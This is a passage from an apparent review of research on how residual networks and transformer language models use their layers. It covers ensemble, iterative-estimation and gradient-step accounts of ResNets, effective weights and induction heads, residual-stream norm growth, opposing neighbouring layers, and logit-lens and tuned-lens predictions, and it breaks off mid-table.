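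This expansion separates averaging from composition. In the sum multiplied by λ, each block responds only to the original input, as a member of an ensemble would. The sum multiplied by λ² contains the responses of later blocks to what earlier blocks added. A network with 54 blocks has 1,431 pairs of an earlier and a later block, so their interactions could matter even if each one is weak. Dherin and Munn also note that the paths share weights, unlike the members of an ordinary ensemble.

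Another NIPS reviewer proposed a simpler explanation, that ResNets are robust because each block's output is small compared with the sum of all the outputs. The reviewer also objected that the blocks might all "vote" the same way, which would make the ensemble useless. Veit and colleagues had claimed in the title of an early version of the paper that residual networks "are exponential ensembles". In the published title they claim only that the networks behave like ensembles, and they thank the reviewers for suggesting the new title.

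### Why short paths dominate training

The number of paths through exactly k of the 54 blocks is the number of ways to choose k items out of 54. It peaks at k = 27, and more than 95% of the paths go through 19 to 35 blocks, but these paths contribute little to training.

Training adjusts the weights by means of gradients, which measure how the loss responds to a small change in each number in the network. It computes them backwards from the output. For three blocks, the gradient at the input depends on the product

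(1 + f3′)(1 + f2′)(1 + f1′)

Multiplying out this product gives eight terms, one per path, even when the blocks are nonlinear. Veit and colleagues ran images forward through the whole trained network, then sent the gradient back along randomly chosen single paths, taking 1,000 measurements for each path length. The size of the gradient fell roughly exponentially with the number of blocks on the path. They multiplied the gradient size for each length by the number of paths of that length and found that almost all of the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths.

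Veit and colleagues then trained a new ResNet using only 23 randomly chosen blocks for each batch of images, so that its paths contained 11.5 blocks on average. Its error was 5.96%, against 6.10% for the ordinary network, which was not a statistically significant difference. They concluded that training doesn't need the long paths, and that ResNets are trainable because gradients can travel back along short paths without vanishing. Kaiming He and colleagues had considered vanishing gradients an unlikely cause of the trouble with plain networks, since the gradients in theirs had a healthy size.

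The dominance of short paths could also explain why ResNets tolerate missing blocks. A path survives only if it avoids every removed block, so longer paths are more likely to be lost. Removing 10 blocks leaves about a third of the five-block paths but only about one in 2,800 of the 27-block paths.

Short gradient paths do not imply short computations, though. The gradient along the path that goes only through block 40 depends on f40′, whose value depends on an input that all 39 earlier blocks helped produce. The retraining experiment is more direct evidence, but even there each batch passed through 23 blocks in sequence, or 46 convolutional layers.

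*Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) reports a stronger test, using networks that are actually shallow and whose blocks each add up several functions run in parallel. With 14 layers and ten functions per block, the error on CIFAR-10 was 6.42%, close to the 6.37% of a 110-layer ResNet with about as many weights. With 8 layers and 23 functions per block, the error rose to 7.37%. So parallel functions can replace most, but not all, of the 110 layers on this task.

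The balance between short and long paths may also change as a network learns. In *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, Littwin and Wolf (2016) used models from statistical physics to argue that the ensemble is at first mostly shallower than half the network's depth and deepens during training.

### Blocks that estimate the same features

Greff and colleagues replied that the ensemble explanation doesn't account for how a block can still work when removing earlier blocks has changed its input. They proposed that all the blocks in a stage estimate the same features, so removing one makes the next block's input less accurate but doesn't change which features that input represents.

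In their definition from the first section, S is the value that a feature finally reaches in a stage, s(k) is its value after block k, and E[s(k) − S] = 0. The same equation holds for block k − 1, and subtracting one from the other gives

E[s(k) − s(k−1)] = 0

In a ResNet, s(k) − s(k−1) is what block k adds to the feature, so the block's contribution must average zero over all inputs, though it can raise the value for one picture and lower it for another. This would also help to explain the removal results, because removing a block that added the same large constant for every picture would shift the input of every later block. One of the NIPS reviewers had already inferred from the robustness of ResNets that their blocks add no significant constant, and wondered why.

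Greff and colleagues tested the prediction on 5,000 ImageNet images with a trained ResNet-50, whose four stages have 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks. In the first three stages, the average error s(k) − S stayed close to zero, and its spread shrank from block to block. The fourth stage did not fit the prediction, because its blocks systematically underestimated the final values. Greff and colleagues suggested that this stage was a weak link in the architecture, but it may be doing something other than refinement.

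The results for the first three stages are compatible with refinement but don't establish it. The error s(k) − S is minus the sum of the contributions still to come. Its spread would shrink towards the end of a stage even if these contributions were unrelated, because fewer of them remain. A zero average also allows a feature to change its meaning completely. For example, a unit could represent colour with the values (1, 1, −1, −1) for the red cat, red dog, blue cat and blue dog from the previous section. A block that adds (0, −2, 2, 0), which averages zero, would make the unit represent the animal instead, with the values (1, −1, 1, −1).

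Looking at what a unit responds to is a better check. Greff and colleagues reproduce images by Chu and colleagues that show what activates one filter in each of the three blocks of a ResNet-50's first stage. In the first block, three of the nine patches that activated the filter most showed light sources, and six showed reflections on shiny surfaces. In later blocks, eight of the nine showed reflections. The filter became more selective but still responded mostly to reflections, though this is only one example.

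Greff and colleagues kept the hierarchy but assigned each level of abstraction to a stage instead of a layer. A learned projection between stages converts the representation to its new size, and they propose that a new level begins there. ResNet-50 would then have about four levels instead of fifty. This fits with what Veit and colleagues found, that the blocks at these transitions are the most harmful to remove. Standard transformers have no such transitions, so their design doesn't show where one level would end and the next begin.

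Adding to features, as residual layers do, was not always the best way to update them. Highway networks, a slightly older design, use learned gates to control how much of each feature's old value to keep and how much of a new value to use. Greff and colleagues compared gated and residual layers in a small language model that builds its representations of words from characters. Perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the next word better, was 79.1 with gated layers and 91.3 with residual layers, only slightly better than the 92.6 with plain layers. Greff and colleagues suggest that this task requires the model to replace some features depending on which others it has detected.

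### Blocks as small steps down the loss

Jastrzębski and colleagues defined refinement by its effect on the loss. Write L(h) for the loss if the final classifier received the representation h directly. A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point from its value and slope there. For a block that adds the vector F to h,

L(h + F) = L(h) + F · ∇L(h) + terms of order F²

Here ∇L(h) is the gradient of the loss with respect to h, and the dot is the same product as in the formula for CKA. If F is small, the last terms are negligible, and the block lowers the loss whenever F · ∇L(h) is negative. For example, if the gradient is (2, −1) and the block adds (−0.1, 0.1), the loss changes by about −0.2 − 0.1 = −0.3.

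Applying the expansion to each block from i to the last one gives

L(h(n)) ≈ L(h(i)) + Σ F_j · ∇L(h(j))

Training reduces the left-hand side, which it can do by making the products on the right negative. Small contributions therefore tend to point within 90° of the negative gradient. A block that does this takes a step down the loss, much as training does, but the step changes the representation of one picture instead of the weights. Not every block has to, since training lowers only the sum and one product can be positive if the others compensate.

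Jastrzębski and colleagues tested the prediction on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. They used four architectures, two of which had no learned projection between stages.

| Network | Blocks | Transition between stages | Effect of removing the first blocks on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 3 stages of 18 | Learned projection | Limited |
| Wide ResNet | 3 stages of 4 | Learned projection | Limited |
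| Average-pooling ResNet | 3 stages of 10 | Averages over 2×2 squares | Catastrophic |
| Single-representation ResNet | 1 stage of 10 | None | Catastrophic |

For each block, they computed the cosine of the angle between its contribution and the gradient. The cosine is −1 for a step straight down the gradient and 0 for a step at right angles to it. The average cosine was negative for all blocks in all four networks, especially for the later blocks. For the last block of ResNet-110 it was only around −0.1, so even this block's step was mostly at right angles to the gradient.

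The result carries over to transformers in a weaker form. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues repeated the measurement on Pythia 6.9B, a 32-layer language model, in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). The cosine between a layer's contribution and the gradient was negative at least 95% of the time at every layer, but its size never exceeded 0.05. Chance cannot explain this, because 95% of the cosines between random vectors of the same length were above −0.0006. Still, a cosine of −0.05 corresponds to an angle of about 93°, so nearly all of the contribution is at right angles to the gradient. This part may contain features that only later layers use.

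### Early blocks, late blocks and repeated blocks

To measure how much each block changes the representation, Jastrzębski and colleagues divided the length of its contribution by the length of its input. In the two networks without learned projections, the ratio was as high as two for the first blocks and fell steadily with depth. In ResNet-110 and the wide ResNet, the early blocks stood out much less. Jastrzębski and colleagues infer that learned projections build most of the new features, and that early blocks build them in networks without projections. The four networks also differ in width and number of blocks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the projections.

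Late blocks mainly decided borderline cases. Jastrzębski and colleagues looked at pictures for which a change of less than 10% in probability would flip the answer between right and wrong. Across the last five blocks of ResNet-110, a large share of the pictures that were borderline after one block were corrected by the next, but the loss rose slightly on pictures that the network already classified correctly.

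If late blocks all refine the same estimate, repeating one of them should improve it further. Jastrzębski and colleagues ran the last block of a trained ResNet-110 for 20 extra steps. The activations exploded, so the researchers scaled down the block's output. With this scaling, the extra steps raised accuracy on borderline test pictures from 43% to 53%. But there were only about 51 such pictures, so the gain was roughly five pictures out of the 10,000 in the test set. The loss on the whole test set increased.

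They also trained a ResNet-110 in which all blocks after the first four of each stage shared their weights. This network did worse on the validation images than a ResNet-38, which has about the same number of weights. The activations exploded here as well. Sharing worked better once each repetition had its own batch normalisation, a step that rescales each channel using its mean and standard deviation over a batch of images.

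| Network | Weights | Test error, CIFAR-10 | Test error, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-38 | 0.57 million | 6.99% | 29.66% |
| ResNet-110, shared blocks with separate normalisation | 0.57 million | 6.62% | 29.94% |
| ResNet-146, shared blocks with separate normalisation | 0.58 million | 6.82% | 29.49% |
| ResNet-182, shared blocks with separate normalisation | 0.58 million | 6.97% | 29.33% |
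| ResNet-110 | 1.7 million | 6.13% | 27.54% |

The best networks with shared blocks had 110 layers on CIFAR-10 and 182 on CIFAR-100, and they beat ResNet-38 by only 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points. The ResNet-110 without shared weights beat ResNet-38 by 0.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 on CIFAR-100, but it had three times as many weights as ResNet-38. Although late blocks may do similar work, they are not interchangeable.

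### Averaging, estimation and gradient steps as separate claims

All three explanations predict that a ResNet can lose a block without much harm, so removing blocks cannot distinguish between them. The explanations differ on what a block does with the results of earlier blocks.

| Explanation | What a block does | Evidence against it would be |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging over paths | Makes its own contribution to a sum, largely independent of the others | Strong interactions between blocks |
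| Iterative estimation | Corrects the current values of a fixed set of features | Units that change their meaning within a stage |
| Gradient steps | Moves the current representation in a direction that lowers the loss | Contributions at right angles to the gradient, or pointing up it |

Gradient steps and iterative estimation can each occur without the other. A block can lower the loss by computing a new feature instead of refining an existing estimate. A block in an early stage can also make an edge detector more accurate without immediately affecting the loss, because the classifier cannot use edges directly.

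Repeating a block can show whether it is averaging or estimating. Suppose the right value of a feature is 1 and the network has already reached it. An estimating block would add nothing more, however often it ran, while a block that contributes a fixed share of an average would add its share each time and push the value further past 1. The exploding activations in ResNet-110 suggest that its last block was not correcting towards a fixed value, even though on average it lowered the loss on pictures.

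## How do transformer layers communicate through the residual stream?

Transformer layers only add to the residual stream, whereas many ResNets also apply a nonlinear function to the sum. This makes it easier to trace how a layer uses the results of earlier layers in a transformer than in a ResNet. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) used this additive structure in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* to work out from the weights which layers can affect each other directly. They studied language models with at most two attention layers and no MLPs, and left out normalisation, which they treated as a rescaling.

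### Effective weights between distant layers

A sublayer starts by multiplying the vector it receives by a matrix of input weights, and ends by multiplying its result by a matrix of output weights. To keep the notation short, suppose each layer has a single sublayer. Let z(i) be the numbers that layer i has computed just before it applies its output weights W_out(i). Its contribution is then W_out(i) z(i), and the stream that reaches a later layer j is

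h(j) = h(0) + Σ W_out(i) z(i)

where h(0) is the token's embedding (its initial vector) and the sum covers all layers before j. Layer j multiplies this by its input weights:

W_in(j) h(j) = W_in(j) h(0) + Σ W_in(j) W_out(i) z(i)

The product W_in(j) W_out(i) acts like a direct connection from layer i to layer j, however many layers lie between them. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights, also known as effective weights.

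In a stream with three entries, for example, layer 2 might compute one number and write it with output weights (1, 1, 0), so a result of 5 adds (5, 5, 0) to the stream. If layer 9 has input weights (2, 1, 0), the effective weight from layer 2 to layer 9 is 2·1 + 1·1 + 0·0 = 3, and layer 9 receives 3·5 = 15. If layer 12 has input weights (1, −1, 4), its effective weight from layer 2 is 1·1 − 1·1 + 4·0 = 0. Layer 12 then receives nothing directly from layer 2, although it uses both entries that layer 2 changed. Layer 2 can still affect layer 12 indirectly through layer 9 if the effective weight from layer 9 to layer 12 is not zero.

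To compare pairs of attention heads, Elhage and colleagues divide the size of the product by the sizes of the two matrices. A matrix's size here is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the example, this gives 3/√10, or about 0.95, for layers 2 and 9, and 0 for layers 2 and 12. An attention head typically works with 64 or 128 dimensions of a stream that has hundreds or thousands, so two heads can easily use different dimensions. In one two-layer model, most pairs of heads scored lower than random matrices of the same shapes would.

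The stream has too few dimensions to give each MLP unit a separate direction. An MLP usually has four times as many units as the stream has dimensions, so after 25 layers, the units that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions 100 to 1. Many of their directions must overlap, and this overlap creates effective weights that serve no purpose.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* looks for interference weights in a one-layer transformer without normalisation, where effective weights can be calculated exactly by multiplying the model's weights together. This turned the model's 2.9 million weights into about 331 million effective ones. The largest effective weight from the token "IN" to the output favoured "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight could only make predictions worse. Removing the 70% of effective weights that had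 the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01. A large effective weight therefore shows that two parts of a model could communicate, but we have to measure its effect on the output to tell whether that communication is useful.

### How an induction head depends on an earlier layer

Elhage and colleagues found a clear case of composition in attention heads that continue repeated text. Each attention head has three sets of input weights, which turn a token's vector into a query, a key and a value. To decide how much one token attends to another, the head takes the dot product of the first token's query and the second's key. It converts these dot products into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average the values. An earlier layer can therefore change where a later head attends by altering its queries and keys, or what information it moves by altering its values.

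An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that came after it. Given the text "red fox red", it predicts "fox". To do this, the head has to attend to "fox" because "red" came before it, but the embedding of "fox" contains no information about the previous word. A head in an earlier layer has to supply this information by attending from each token to the one before it and writing that token's identity into the residual stream.

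In a simplified version, the stream has two entries for the current token and two for the previous one, and the codes are (1, 0) for "red" and (0, 1) for "fox". The induction head uses the current token as its query and the previous token as its key. At the second "red", the query is (1, 0), which gives these scores:

| Token | Current token | Previous token (key) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First "red" | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
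| "fox" | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Second "red" | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |

If the weights scale up these scores enough, nearly all the attention goes to "fox", and the head raises the probability of "fox" as the next word. Without the previous-token head, all the keys would be (0, 0) and all the scores 0, so the induction head would attend to every token equally. Swapping the two layers would have the same effect.

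In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analysed most closely, the only substantial composition linked one first-layer head, which mainly attended to the previous token, to the keys of several second-layer heads, called induction heads. When the researchers ran the model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, the induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the current token's previous occurrence, although knowing which words usually go together was no help. One-layer models did not develop induction heads.

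The other heads in the two-layer model mostly worked independently. Each attended to an earlier token and adjusted the probabilities of certain next tokens, and the model added up the adjustments. So even in a two-layer model, some heads build on earlier results while others in the same layer contribute to the prediction independently.

### Why an additive stream fits both accounts

Although each layer only adds to the residual stream, a transformer could in principle replace its whole representation at every layer instead of making small corrections. *The Transformer Cookbook*, which collects methods for writing algorithms directly into a transformer's weights, includes a construction that cancels the residual connection. To make a layer output f(x), the designer has its MLP compute f(x) − x. Adding the input x then gives exactly f(x), as in a network without residual connections.

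A transformer could also work entirely by refinement, with every layer adding a correction along the same direction, like the second toy network from the first section.

Effective weights don't distinguish sequential refinement from hierarchical feature extraction either, because a layer needs to read earlier results in both. In refinement, a layer reads an estimate and corrects it by writing back along the same direction, while in feature extraction it reads an intermediate result and writes a new feature. To tell the two apart, researchers have to look at what a layer writes in response to what it reads.

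### Normalisation and the growing stream

In a pre-norm transformer, each sublayer receives a normalised copy of the stream. Many current models use RMSNorm, a simpler version of layer normalisation that doesn't subtract the mean. For a vector h with d entries,

Norm(h) = g ⊙ h / RMS(h), with RMS(h) = ‖h‖ / √d

Here ‖h‖ is the length (norm) of h, and ⊙ multiplies each entry by a learned gain from the vector g. Normalisation therefore divides every effective weight into a layer by the same number, RMS(h), which varies with the input. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), the next layer's computation depends far more on the stream's direction than on its scale.

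This matters because the stream vector usually grows from layer to layer. Suppose a layer writes a feature with strength 1 when the stream vector has length 10, so the feature makes up a tenth of the normalised vector. If no later layer changes the feature and the stream vector grows to length 50, the feature makes up only a fiftieth. A new contribution of strength 1 would then also make up a fiftieth, down from a tenth earlier.

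*Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, a 2023 post on the AI Alignment Forum, measured this growth in several models. In GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, the norm increased by about 4.5% per layer from layer 5 to layer 41, which multiplies it by about 4.9 over those 36 steps. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports growth of 11% per layer in GPT-2 small, 8% in Gemma-2-2B and 33% in Qwen3-8B-Base, with the norm growing by total factors of 4.3, 1.5 and 4.4 over the layers it analysed. *LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) reports that the norm often grows by several orders of magnitude from the embedding to the last layer.

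For the residual stream's norm to grow exponentially, later layers have to write larger vectors. If every layer added a vector of the same length, the norm would grow roughly with the square root of the number of layers if the directions were random, and in proportion to that number if they were all the same. In GPT2-XL, later layers did write larger vectors, and this growth was at least partly built into the weights. The weights that control how attention heads transform what they move grew at about the same rate as the attention outputs. When the MLPs were given random vectors of a fixed size, their outputs also grew with depth at the expected rate from layer 30 to 43.

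The contributions in GPT2-XL also pointed partly along the existing stream. A contribution at right angles to the stream would need about 30% of the stream's length to lengthen it by 4.5%, since √(1.045² − 1) ≈ 0.30, and the sublayer outputs were far smaller than that. This might mean that layers strengthen features already present, as a refining layer would. But the norm can also depend on a few enormous entries. Srivastava and Kanan cite earlier work that found activations more than 3,000 times the average size, so growth in the norm is weak evidence about most features.

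The post's tentative explanation is that normalisation makes old information hard to delete. To remove a vector v from the stream, a layer has to add −v, but its normalised input does not include v's original length. It is easier to write new features at a larger scale, which makes the old ones relatively small. Deletion must be possible, though, because the norm fell in some layers of several models from the research group EleutherAI. These models may have learned to predict the scale.

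*Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves an upper bound on the final activations of the form (1 + C)^D, where D is the number of layers and C depends on how strongly training penalises large weights. This bound allows activations to grow exponentially with depth but does not require it. The proof uses a simplified transformer with one attention head per layer and no MLPs.

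Researchers disagree about whether growth of the residual stream is a problem. *SiameseNorm* (2026) describes it as diluting the contributions of deeper layers, which affects how much a model benefits from extra depth. Srivastava and Kanan consider it useful. In 16 language models, they found that the learned gains g change systematically with depth, and they suggest that the gains give each layer information about its position in the stack. They then trained models whose gains follow an explicit function of depth. At 1.3 billion parameters, the stream grew even more, yet the model matched the loss of an ordinary pre-norm model with an estimated 3.4 times less computation. So growth need not harm a model if each layer also adjusts how strongly it reads from and writes to the stream.

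### Neighbouring layers that oppose each other

Each layer can add new information to the residual stream or strengthen what is there, and some layers may also remove information. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of removal in some MLP units, whose input and output weights pointed in nearly opposite directions. Such a unit would respond to a feature by writing its negative, which they suggested frees up space in the stream.

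Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that layers often write vectors that oppose each other. They ran seven families of language models on about 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and computed the cosine between the contributions of every pair of layers at the same token. In five families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), neighbouring layers had an average cosine of about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. The opposition was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers. Layers further apart wrote vectors that were mostly at right angles or pointed in similar directions. GPT-2 and the Phi models did not show the pattern.

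A cosine of −0.2 between two layers' contributions leaves most of the first contribution intact. Suppose one layer adds (1, 0) and the next adds a vector of the same length, (−0.2, 0.98). Together they add (0.8, 0.98). The second layer cancels a fifth of the first layer's contribution, but most of what it adds is perpendicular to that contribution.

Chance can't explain such values. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 entries in its stream, and the cosine between two random vectors of that length has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. Real contributions would vary more than this by chance, because they cluster in a smaller set of directions. For the layers with the strongest opposition, 500 to 800 directions accounted for 80% of the variation. Patrawala and colleagues therefore also compared one layer's contribution at one token with the next layer's contribution at a different token. These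 cosines averaged −0.004, with a standard deviation of 0.033, so even −0.1 is about three standard deviations below the average. The comparison also shows that neighbouring layers aren't merely adding constant, opposing vectors, since those would oppose each other across tokens too.

The pattern develops during training. OLMo 7B showed no consistent opposition after 5% of its training. By 21%, the opposition had appeared in the middle layers, and it then strengthened and spread. Two OLMo 2 models developed it similarly.

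### What happens when the earlier contribution changes

Opposing contributions could have a common cause, without one layer responding to the other. To test this, Patrawala and colleagues scaled a layer's contribution a to (1 + α)a before the next layer received it. For α between −1 and 1, the next layer's opposition rose almost linearly with α. It was stronger when they doubled the contribution (α = 1). When they removed the contribution (α = −1), the cosine became positive in some cases, particularly in early layers, which means the next layer partly restored what was missing. The opposition began to weaken when α exceeded 2.

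They also asked whether the next layer shrinks the whole contribution or only parts of it. They took the layer's Jacobian J, which contains the response of each output entry to a small change in each input entry, averaged it with its transpose, and computed the eigenvectors of the result. If v is an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, adding a small amount ε of v to the input changes the layer's contribution by λε along v, so the stream ends up with (1 + λ)ε in that direction. The layer removes the change completely at λ = −1, leaves it unchanged at λ = 0, and increases it by half at λ = 0.5.

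For 50 pairs of opposing layers, the eigenvalues for the directions in which the earlier layer's contribution was largest formed two groups, one near −1 and another near 0.5. For 50 pairs without opposition, they clustered around 0. So in opposing pairs, the next layer removes some parts of the earlier contribution and strengthens others. However, the fifty directions examined for each pair made up only a little over 15% of the contribution's variance, and each eigenvalue λ measures only the response along its own direction v. A layer that removes a feature may also write a related one in another direction, which the eigenvalue would not reveal.

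The MLPs seem to do most of the correcting. Their outputs opposed those of the preceding MLP and attention sublayer, while attention outputs tended to agree with each other.

### Over-writing or rejected candidates?

Patrawala and colleagues find that normalisation does not fully explain the pattern. A sublayer that cannot detect the length of the stream might write too much, and the next layer might then remove some of it. But Gemma 2 also normalises the outputs of its sublayers, which should make the length of the stream more predictable, and it showed the pattern more strongly than the first Gemma. OLMo 2 normalises only the outputs and showed it too. A correction for excess length should also shrink the whole contribution evenly, which does not fit the two groups of eigenvalues.

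Patrawala and colleagues propose that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer removes the wrong ones. In their example, a layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million" at the token "202" in the number "1,808,202", and the next layer, after gathering more context, would keep only the right one. The idea is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

The indirect evidence is that opposition is more frequent where context matters more. In Llama 3.1 8B, a line break had an average of 12.4 neighbouring pairs with a cosine below −0.1, compared with 7.6 for "sustainability". The special token that opens every text, which has no context, had none. Each additional 1,000 tokens of context went with about one more such pair. Some high-ranking words, such as "Jul" and "Today", are weaker evidence because they probably come from a fixed header. Each occurred once in each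 of the 100 prompts, with no variation in its score.

It is also unclear why GPT-2 and Phi differ. Patrawala and colleagues suggest dropout as a cause. Dropout is a training technique that sets random activations to zero, and both designs apply it to the outputs of the sublayers. They did not test this explanation by training models with and without dropout.

### Does correction count as refinement?

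The same negative cosine can arise in at least three ways. The table gives made-up values of a feature in the stream before layer i, after layer i, and after layer i + 1.

| Case | Values of the feature | What the next layer does |
|---|---|---|
| Overshoot | 0 → 1.5 → 1 | Brings an estimate closer to its final value |
| Rejected candidate | 0 → 1 → 0 | Removes a feature that should not be there |
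| Used and cleared | 0 → 1 → 0 | Uses the feature to compute another one, then deletes it |

Overshoot is refinement as Greff and colleagues define it, because the error falls at each step, from 1 to 0.5 to 0. A rejected candidate fits their definition only at the second step, because the first step introduces a new error. A feature that the next layer uses and then removes from the stream is still part of a composition.

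The experiment that varied α favours a form of estimation over averaging. If layers contributed independently to an average, doubling one layer's contribution would not change what its neighbours write. A layer that moves features towards target values would subtract from them when they are too high and add to them when they are too low, much as Patrawala and colleagues observed. But this doesn't exclude composition, because they measured only how much the next layer wrote along or against the direction of the earlier contribution. If layers do use features before deleting them, removing a feature just before the next layer reads it should also change what that layer writes in other directions.

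## Is the prediction refined from layer to layer?

After its last layer, a transformer turns the residual stream into a probability for every possible next token. The stream has the same number of entries at every layer, so researchers can apply this step after an earlier layer to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. If the layers refine a prediction, the predictions from early layers should be rough versions of the final one, and those from later layers should get steadily closer to it.

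### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues credit this method, the logit lens, to the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, who applied it to GPT-2 in 2020 and found that the readings converged fairly steadily on the final output. As a formula,

LogitLens(h(l)) = softmax(W_U · Norm(h(l)))

The unembedding matrix W_U contains one vector for each token in the vocabulary. A token's score, or logit, is the dot product of its vector with the normalised stream. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. The final stream is h(l) plus everything that later layers add, so the logit lens in effect sets the later contributions to zero.

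The logit lens treats the later layers' contribution as zero, which can be a poor approximation. Suppose a model has no normalisation and only two tokens, "fox" with the vector (1, 0) and "dog" with (0, 1). If the stream at some layer is (1, 2), the logit lens gives "dog" a probability of 73%. But if the later layers add about (3, 0) whatever the input, which the logit lens leaves out, the final stream is about (4, 2) and the model gives "fox" a probability of about 88%.

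Real models have this problem too. Belrose and colleagues compared each token's average probability under the logit lens with its average probability in the final output of GPT-Neo-2.7B. At most layers, the KL divergence between the two distributions was around 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the outputs of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits. In more than half of the layers of two other models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens often just returned the input token.

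The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced, adds a learned correction for each layer:

TunedLens(h(l)) = LogitLens(A(l) h(l) + b(l))

The vector b(l) represents what later layers add on average, which is (3, 0) in the example. The matrix A(l) converts the directions layer l uses for its features into those the last layer uses. Training adjusts A(l) and b(l), but not the model, to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final output and the reading. The reading is therefore trained to match the model's own prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct.

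With this correction, readings came much closer to the final output and tended to improve smoothly from layer to layer. A correction trained on one layer usually worked on nearby layers with a modest loss of accuracy, so neighbouring layers represent the prediction in similar ways.

The improvement also appears with the logit lens, which needs no training. *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* (Brothers, Tien and colleagues, 2024) used it to read each layer of GPT2-XL as the model predicted the last word of 330 English idioms. The median loss on the right word fell at nearly every layer, even for idioms that the model completed wrongly. This fits Jastrzębski and colleagues' definition of refinement, which counts any step that lowers the loss.

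### From "neighborhood" to "positive"

Predictions for individual prompts look less orderly than the averages. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) lists the tuned lens's top tokens as the 32-layer Llama3-8B labels a text as positive or negative after seeing four solved examples. At layer 6 the top token was "neighborhood", and from layer 7 to layer 14 it was a line break. Around layers 17 and 18, "love" and "neutral" appeared in second place. From layer 19 to layer 29 the top token was "positive".

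Moving from "neutral" to "positive" could count as refining an estimate, because "neutral" is the right kind of word even though it was not one of the permitted answers. But it is hard to see "neighborhood" or a line break as a rough version of "positive".

Later layers can also lose a correct answer. *Darkness Visible* (2026) applied the tuned lens to a 12-layer model on 204,800 tokens. The share of tokens for which the top prediction was correct rose at every layer, from 9.0% after the first to 39.0% after the last. The correct token ranked first after at least one layer for 47% of tokens, but for about a sixth of these it no longer ranked first after the last layer. Some of those earlier correct predictions were probably luck, since common words like "the" are often correct by chance.

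### How MLPs promote groups of words

If layers refine a prediction, their contributions should raise the scores of plausible next words. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, tested this for MLPs. They split the output of an MLP into the contributions of its units:

m = Σ c_i v_i

Here c_i is the activation of unit i, and v_i is the fixed vector of weights through which it writes to the stream. Let e_w be the unembedding vector of token w. Leaving out normalisation, adding c_i v_i to the stream adds c_i (e_w · v_i) to the token's score. Before softmax divides by the total, this multiplies the token's probability by

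exp(c_i (e_w · v_i))

If c_i = 2 and e_w · v_i = 0.7, the factor is e^1.4, or about 4. For the same c_i, a token with e_w · v_i = −0.7 gets a factor of about a quarter. Since v_i is the same for every input, each unit has a fixed ranking of the whole vocabulary, and the input determines only how strongly the unit applies that ranking.

Geva and colleagues asked graduate students to look for patterns in the 30 highest-ranked tokens of randomly chosen units, ten per layer. The top tokens of one unit in GPT-2 included "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi", and those of another included "which", "whose" and "whom". In a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia, 55.1% of the top tokens fitted a pattern, compared with 22.7% for random vectors. In GPT-2, 37% did, compared with 16% for random vectors. The students found patterns in all layers, but the results for random vectors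 show that people also see some patterns by chance.

A token can take the lead because units raise its score or because they lower its competitors' scores. For 2,000 sentences, Geva and colleagues examined the ten units with the largest contributions in each layer of a 24-layer GPT-2. When the model's eventual answer moved into first place for good, these units raised its score by 1.3 on average. When a leading token fell furthest down the ranking, they still raised its score by 0.1 on average, so it lost its place mainly because other tokens rose.

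This seems to conflict with the finding of Patrawala and colleagues that neighbouring layers often write opposing vectors. But they did not find that pattern in some model families, including GPT-2, so promotion may be less dominant in newer models.

Increasing the weight of just ten units reduced the toxicity of GPT-2's text by almost half, so the rankings give some information about the units' causal effect on the output. They don't show what activates a unit, though. The activation c_i can depend on a feature that several earlier layers built up, so a unit could be at the end of a hierarchy and still act directly on the prediction.

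### Early guesses and later replacements

Gupta and colleagues propose that language models "guess, then refine". They applied Belrose and colleagues' tuned lenses to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B, using Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. They also grouped tokens by their frequency in Wikipedia, where the ten most frequent tokens make up about a quarter of the text.

After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top-ranked predictions were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with about 33% of the final predictions. Almost 80% of those early predictions had changed by the last layer. When the first layer's top token was outside the thousand most frequent, it changed nearly every time. Gupta and colleagues' explanation is that early layers have gathered little context and cannot yet access the facts stored in middle layers, so a common word is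 the best available guess.

They count any change of the top token as refinement. This definition is much looser than Greff and colleagues', since it includes a change from "the" to "Paris" even though "the" is not a rough estimate of "Paris". Frequent changes show that the early prediction was provisional, but later layers could just as well be computing the answer from new features as refining an earlier estimate.

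Gupta and colleagues then asked at which layer the model's final choice first reaches the top rank. The table gives approximate averages for Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers.

| Token that the model ends up predicting | Layer at which it first ranks top |
|---|---|
| Determiner, such as "the" | 5 |
| Noun, verb or adjective | 20 |
| Fact that is one token long | 15 |
| Fact of three tokens: first token | 27 |
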